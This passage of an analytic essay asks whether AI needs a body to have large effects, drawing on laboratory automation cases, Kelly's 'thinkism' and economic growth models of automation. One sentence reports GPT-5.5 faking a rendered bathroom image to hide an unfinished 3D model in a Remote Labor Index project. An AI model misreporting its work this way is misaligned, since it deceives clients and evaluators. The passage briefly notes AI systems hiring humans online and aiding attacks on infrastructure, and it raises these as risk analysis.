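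A reasoner can also pay strangers to act for it. The protein designs went to organisations that test such designs for others, and Ginkgo itself paid a company to produce DNA in bulk. Mazeika and colleagues excluded Upwork's local photography category because the work requires someone to be there in person. A client that exists only online could in principle hire a photographer through Upwork, if it could pay and pass any identity checks. The money-making agent imagined by Ma and Narayanan needed a cooperative human for such checks.

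In both laboratory cases, people at the AI companies arranged the work and paid for it. The cases are therefore good evidence that a model can use physical help it is given, but very little evidence that it could get that help by itself. GPT-5 could not choose the procedures, because Ginkgo let it specify only the contents of each plate. Automatic checks rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. Of the 480 plates that passed these checks over the six rounds, only two had basic errors. On one of them, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in each well.

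Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment itself. This would cut some of the time spent waiting for people, but not the time an experiment takes or the cost of the materials.

### Thinkism and its limits

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the mistake of ignoring such delays "thinkism". His essay *Thinkism* criticises the idea that a superhuman AI would solve the world's scientific problems almost at once.

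1. Nobody can work out how a cell ages, or how to build a working fusion reactor, from what people have already published. The necessary data do not exist yet.
2. Only experiments can supply the data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.
3. Simulations run faster, but people have to test them against the real thing, which again takes time.

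Kelly argues that an AI must be "embodied in the world" to be useful, and that the world will often set its pace. Without experiments, he writes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results".

Reasoning alone can produce results in mathematics and, largely, in software. The natural sciences also need experiments, because some questions about causes can't be answered by passive observation, however much data it yields. But scientists have often not drawn every conclusion from the data they already have. The map of Venus, for example, came from images that had been available for three decades. Kelly therefore goes too far in saying that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

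Kelly's example comes from a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. The first part no longer sounds absurd. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has won its creators a Nobel Prize, and outside organisations have tested Claude's designs.

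The last part still looks like thinkism. Suppose the machine needs ten new proteins, and each design has an independent 50 percent chance of working, as Mythos 5.1's did. The chance that all ten work the first time is about one in a thousand. If the AI instead had a laboratory test ten designs for each protein, the chance of finding a working version of all ten would be about 99 percent. One round of tests would improve the odds far more than moderately better designs would.

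Kelly's argument shows that a reasoner needs access to action, but not that it needs a body of its own. GPT-5 needed experiments, and it got them through someone else's laboratory. The conclusion about embodiment therefore follows only if "embodiment" is used loosely, to include acting through others.

Amodei accepts most of the premises and still expects much faster progress. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production, and Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that might limit a very intelligent AI in the same way:

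- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, clinical trials and people's habits.
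- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei thinks that a powerful AI could find ways around some of these limits over time, such as by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He estimates that such an AI would make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century into one year, because people would have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment an "irreducible" number of times.

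Kelly mostly considers how long an experiment takes, while Amodei also considers how many are needed and how many can run at once. Suppose a cheese takes a year to ripen. A cheesemaker who needs ten attempts, each based on the last, would take ten years. A better cheesemaker who needs three attempts would take three years, and one who makes many versions at a time might take two. Each would still need at least a year if they have to taste the ripe cheese.

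The laboratory cases are consistent with this. GPT-5 tested thousands of mixtures in each of only six rounds, and Mythos 5.1 needed fewer tests for each success. But these cases do not confirm the tenfold estimate, because neither measured how much faster a whole field of biology would progress.

Amodei supports the estimate with the history of biology. A small number of discoveries account for much of the progress, the same few people often make them, and many could have come earlier. For example, bacteria use a system called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of viruses. Scientists noticed its distinctive sequences in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei takes this as a sign that ingenuity was scarce. That is partly right, but scientists also needed experiments to find out what the sequences did. And researchers who make several discoveries may have better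 equipment and more money as well as better ideas.

### Data and feedback

Fields that don't need physical tests have two other advantages, either of which could explain much of why AI has done better in them than in fields that do, even if having a body made no difference. They usually have more training data, because their products are already text or code. They also give quicker feedback, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds.

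The Remote Labor Index helps separate these explanations because none of its projects needs physical work. In 2025, the agents' few successes were mainly in writing, programming, images and sound, where models already had well-developed skills. They failed at architecture and animation, although a client can judge that work on a screen too.

Feedback on such projects is slow by the standards of software. Each evaluator takes about 11 minutes, and the Center for AI Safety could not replace them with an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects while people passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom whose actual 3D model was crude and unfinished. Someone has to open the 3D file to notice this. An agent that cannot get reliable criticism has trouble improving its work, whether or not the work is physical.

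Protein design needs laboratory tests, but it also has decades of recorded measurements and good prediction programs, and Mythos 5.1 did very well at it. Smith and colleagues believe that automated laboratories can now produce enough data to train models by reinforcement learning. If so, some experimental fields could become more like programming, with plenty of data and regular feedback, although each result would still take hours and use up materials. Studies of ageing would benefit much less, because researchers would still have to wait for mice to grow old.

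## Economic models of intelligence and physical production

A laboratory discovery changes little until someone manufactures something with it, which raises the third question, whether a system needs a body to have large effects on the world. An economy's equivalent of a body is its factories, vehicles and buildings, and the people who work in them. Economists have long modeled what happens when one input to production grows much faster than another, and several have now applied these models to AI.

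### How intelligence saturates

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people can do remotely, such as writing and planning. The physical sector covers work that someone or something has to be present for, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as construction. Total output is

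*Y* = [τ*P*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − τ)*I*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

Here *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* the output of the intelligence sector. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the physical sector. The parameter ρ, always below 1, sets how easily one output can replace the other. If ρ is positive, the two are substitutes, and enough of either can raise total output without limit. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and total output has a ceiling that only more of the scarcer one can raise. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

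In the kitchen example, *P* would be the hands and stoves, *I* the advice over the telephone, and *Y* the dinners. The table gives *Y* when τ is 0.5.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Complements (ρ = −1), *P* = 1 | Complements, *P* = 2 | Substitutes (ρ = 0.5), *P* = 1 | Substitutes, *P* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
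| 100 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 30 | 33 |

If advice and hands are complements, multiplying the advice by 100 slightly less than doubles the number of dinners, and no amount of advice can raise that number above 2. With that much advice, doubling the hands and stoves nearly doubles the number of dinners, but with very little advice it hardly helps. If the two are substitutes, more advice keeps producing more dinners, and when advice is plentiful, doubling the hands and stoves adds only 8 percent. Which input is the bottleneck therefore depends on ρ and on the starting amount of each.

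Kording and Marinescu believe that ρ is negative, and call the result intelligence saturation. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an article for a general audience, they compare it to baseball, where a batter with an infinitely good brain would still miss balls that were out of reach.

The models treat physical production as nearly fixed because it grows much more slowly than AI. The price of a given AI task, such as generating text, halves about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years.

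Gains from intelligence can be large even if they eventually saturate. In their main simulation, Kording and Marinescu set ρ to −0.67 and τ to 0.2. If *P* and *I* both start at 1, unlimited intelligence would then raise output about elevenfold. If τ were 0.5, the limit would be less than threefold. They chose τ to illustrate a particular pattern in wages and did not estimate it from data, so neither limit is a forecast.

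### Guessing the value of ρ

Nobody has measured ρ directly, although Kording, in a post about the paper titled *Intelligence saturation*, calls it the key parameter. The paper takes an elasticity of 0.6 from a study of how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital (machines and buildings), on the grounds that labour is more like intelligence and capital is more like a physical input.

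This comparison is weak because factory workers supply both physical work and judgement, and a computer-controlled lathe supplies some of each. The estimate measures how easily factories can replace people with machines, not how easily they can replace intelligence with physical work. It may also be too low for long periods. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that firms automate more tasks when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Once firms have had time to do this, labour and capital replace each other more easily than when the set of automated tasks is fixed.

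Kording and Marinescu also offer evidence that more intelligence brings diminishing returns. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. In a study of gifted children with IQs above 140, many participants went on to only moderately successful careers, and two children who were rejected from the study later won Nobel Prizes.

These findings are weak evidence about machine intelligence. Earnings depend on luck, family and occupation as well as on what a person produces, and people differ far less in intelligence from one another than from chimpanzees. A company can also run a million copies of an AI model, which is more like hiring a million workers than raising one worker's IQ.

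The evidence from research is more relevant, because it concerns many minds working together. The number of researchers has grown, but research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year. Physical bottlenecks could explain this, but so could a shortage of easy discoveries, which would slow researchers even if they had unlimited equipment.

Computers provide the best historical test, since they made one kind of intelligence vastly cheaper across the whole economy. Even at their height in the 1990s and 2000s, computers and communications added no more than one percentage point a year to growth. Something else must have held growth back, but it might have been human reasoning, which computers of that time could not replace, rather than physical production.

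Early studies of chatbots also found small effects. Danish workers who used them saved about 3 percent of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 found savings of 1.4 percent across all workers. Those tools mostly helped people with parts of their jobs, whereas newer AI agents can complete a growing share of the projects in the Remote Labor Index from start to finish.

All this evidence is consistent with a negative ρ, but none of it separates a shortage of physical capacity from the other possible causes.

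### How much work can be done remotely

How much AI could do without robots depends partly on how much work can be done remotely. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a database of American occupations, and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman looked at whole jobs rather than tasks, and found that people could do 37 percent of them at home. Those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Kording and Marinescu cite a figure of 60 percent for the share of workers who could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

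The estimates differ partly because people lowered their standards in the pandemic, for example by accepting a video call instead of a visit to the doctor. They also depend on whether researchers count tasks or jobs. Epoch AI found that the top five tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations. An AI without a body could therefore do much of the work in many jobs but take over relatively few completely.

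Epoch AI then put remote and in-person work into the same kind of formula and assumed that AI multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000. The American economy would roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

The lower figure is easy to check. When the elasticity is 0.5 and in-person work makes up 66 percent of the total, unlimited remote work can multiply output by at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Epoch AI also assumes that half of the people whom AI replaces move to in-person work, which increases the number of in-person workers by about a quarter and raises the limit to 1.9. Much of the gain in the pessimistic case thus comes from displaced workers moving to in-person jobs.

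Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet the economy shrank by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to data from 2008 onwards gave an elasticity of 12.9, although Epoch AI warns against relying on the exact number. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers mostly range from 1 to 3, and correcting for publication bias might raise the figure to 4.

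The pandemic is poor evidence for such a high elasticity. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to Epoch AI's article, points out that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and that government spending supported the economy at the same time. An accountant who works from home does the same accounting as before, so the shift to remote work does not show that more accounting can replace bricklaying.

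The reply also shows why an elasticity that is high today could fall later. Suppose an economy has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, and both need some remote and some in-person work. If accounting gets cheaper, customers will readily buy more of it and less bricklaying, so at first remote work seems to replace in-person work very easily. But each firm needs the two kinds of work in nearly fixed proportions, so once most of the economy has shifted to accounting, the accountants run short of in-person work too. In one version, the elasticity starts above 10, but output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level even if remote work increases a thousandfold.

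That example is artificial, but the criticism is sound. Nobody has seen any kind of work become a thousand times more plentiful in a few years, so estimates from ordinary times are a poor guide here. Even so, doubling the economy would be a very large effect for machines that could not do physical work. Doubling it in ten years would require growth of about 7 percent a year.

### Directions for human hands

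The saturation argument assumes that extra intelligence does little to increase physical capacity. One reader of Kording's post objected that if robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, smarter AI should speed up robotics almost as much as office work. Kording and Marinescu list this among the limitations of their model. They suggest renaming the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" if robots could replace people at physical work. The mathematics would still work, but the bottleneck would be whatever machines could not do, which might not be physical.

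Intelligence could also raise physical output before robots improve. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, calls this stage AI-directed human labour. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It would also plan the work of whole factories. This is the telephone call between the two cooks, repeated across an economy and with video. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

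- **More productive workers: about 2 times.** Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run organisations: about 3 times.** The top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers: about 2 times.** People whose office work AI has taken over would move to physical jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

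The third factor is probably too high unless companies also buy more machines. In Kording and Marinescu's simulation, doubling physical workers without adding machines raises physical output by only about 40 percent, because the new workers have to share the existing ones. Lowering the factor from 2 to 1.4 reduces the product from 12 to about 8.

The second factor is more doubtful. A top firm may have better machines, a better location or a more valuable product, and advice cannot supply those to every competitor. Some of its advantage may also come from employing the best workers, which the first factor already includes. A twofold or threefold gain seems easier to defend than a tenfold one. Such a gain would still be a good example of reasoning replacing physical capacity, since each factory and worker would produce more. But it could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently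 people can work.

### Robots that build robots

Robots could raise the limit further, since factories can make more of them and robots can help build the factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could double its number of robots. Both methods assume today's robot hardware and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

1. **Compare what factories produce with what they cost.** In 2022, American manufacturing added value worth a little under half of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.
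2. **Work out how soon a robot pays for itself.** A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen this to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour might then halve it.

The note, which describes itself as rough, concludes that the number of robots would double in about a year, although its appendix says a few years at one point. The last actual doubling took six years. Both of the note's methods assume that money can be turned into any kind of equipment immediately.

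Binder, the Coefficient Giving researcher who argues that hardware is not the bottleneck, has made a more detailed calculation. It uses input–output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity, and machinery makers buy steel.

To illustrate with a single industry, suppose that $100 of yearly output uses up $50 of materials, requires $80 of buildings and machines, and wears out $6 of them. If nobody consumes anything, $44 remains to build more capacity. Since $80 of capacity produces $100 a year, the economy can grow at a rate of 44/80, or 55 percent a year, and doubles in about 15 months. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries to find the mix that lets them all grow at the fastest common rate. That mix has far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

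The list of materials omits labour because Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work. The calculation treats robots and computers as equipment that the economy also has to make. Binder assumes no other new technology and measures physical output instead of gross domestic product (GDP), because prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful.

The calculation gives a doubling time of about a year. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how much this figure depends on the assumptions. Each row below differs from the first only as described.

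| Assumption | Time to double |
|---|---|
| $30,000 robots, and factories that run day and night | 11 months |
| Factories run only as much as they do now | 15 months |
| Robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing | 18 months |
| Solar power with batteries replaces fossil fuels | 18 months |
| New structures take a year, on average, to become useful | 14 months |
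| All mining, including oil and gas, needs 20 times as much equipment | 50 months |
| Mining costs more, construction takes time, and people consume part of the output | 26 months |

In Binder's model, most single changes add only a few months to the doubling time. Körding and Marinescu object that large manufacturing projects take an average of 25.6 months to build, but materials go into a building throughout its construction, so on average they sit unused for only about half that time. A one-year delay adds about three months to the model's doubling time.

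According to Binder's article, even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much, but in the technical series it lengthens the doubling time by about 70 percent. The higher cost is probably closer to that of today's hardware. Robot hands that last six weeks would cost about $100,000 a year for each robot working around the clock, more than three times what Binder assumes for the whole robot. Durable hands therefore matter a good deal, although poor ones would slow this kind of growth without preventing it.

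An economy would have to build the right industries before it could grow that fast. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition while keeping people's consumption at today's level or higher. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they are now such a small part of the economy. Energy takes longest because power stations need so much equipment. With realistic delays and consumption, energy output would take four to five years to double, then about two more years to double again in one typical case. The paper's third part allows factories to change their production methods, and estimates that the economy could eventually double every four to eight months.

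Input–output tables can hide a bottleneck inside an industry. Readers of the original post on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested advanced chips as an example, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but admitted not having studied the problem in detail. Even a small part can halt production if nothing can replace it. Another reader asked who would buy so much output. Binder answers in the article that countries and companies would reinvest most of it to avoid falling behind their rivals. This is plausible for an arms race but less obvious in peacetime.

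The calculation is good evidence that physical production could grow very fast once machines did all the work. The stock of machines would be the bottleneck for the first few years, and a much weaker one after that. The calculation does not establish whether reasoning is enough to reach that point. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Experiments with language models that control robots give this some support, but the models still fail at many ordinary tasks.

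### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists doubt that machines will do all of the work soon. Jones and Tonetti treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. They call the tasks that remain slow "weak links", because output cannot grow much faster than those tasks do. A weak link need not be physical. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation) almost instantly, but a human researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert.

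Jones and Tonetti first use the model to estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines they already had kept improving at the actual rate. In the model, almost all productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Better machines for the same tasks would soon have stopped helping, because people would still have been doing the rest by hand. This supports the idea of saturation, although the result partly follows from the assumption that tasks are complements. It also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti call the weakest part of their work.

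They then run the model forwards. In the January 2026 version of the paper, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. They try three long-run paths. In the first, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. In the second, people always do a small set of tasks, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. The third lies in between. All three look much the same for the first 75 years.

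Part of the reason is that a firm in the model switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves at least five percentage points a year faster than the worker would have. This describes gradual automation well, but it would not fit a robot that paid for itself in weeks, because the first firms to use it would save a great deal immediately.

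Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from assuming an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, rather than from the assumed pace of automation, about 2 percent a year. To see how much the elasticity can matter, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and machines learn to do nine of them in unlimited amounts while people do the tenth as before. Output rises tenfold if the elasticity is 0.5 but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.2.

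But the people who did the other nine tasks would now be free to help with the tenth. If they could all do it equally well, output would rise another tenfold in both cases. Binder makes this point about an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. With 20 times as many people available for that task, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. This holds even if doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. It fails if the last task needs a rare skill, or if the delay comes from something that extra workers cannot speed up, such as a protein that takes 20 hours to form.

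The pace of automation matters more than Bayesian Investor suggests. If firms automated 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 34 years. Binder's calculation begins after machines have taken over all human tasks. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. The two sides disagree more about how soon machines will be able to do the last few tasks than about economics.

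The historical record supports Jones and Tonetti. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that electricity, engines, transistors and the internet transformed American life without apparently changing the country's long-run growth rate. Each automated some tasks, including research tasks, but none could replace most workers, so we cannot tell from this record what would happen if a technology did.

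Other critics question how the models represent AI. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model, since companies can invest to increase their number. Slow improvement in human labour is the main drag on growth in the model, and digital workers could reduce that drag. The economist Ben Golub, reviewing a different growth model, objects to treating ρ as a constant. An AI that begins by doing routine tasks for experienced staff may later replace or manage them, so a complement can become a substitute as it improves. Kording and Marinescu's model also keeps ρ constant. If AI learned to control robots well, additional intelligence could replace more physical labour, and a value of ρ estimated today would be out of date.

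Weak links limit how quickly AI can increase production, but they also make it easier to do damage. Jones points out that breaking a single link can do great harm. An AI that is far better than people at programming could help somebody attack the financial system or a laboratory that handles viruses. A power station takes years to build, but access to its computers may be enough to shut it down. An AI without a body might therefore cause large harms long before it could produce equally large benefits.
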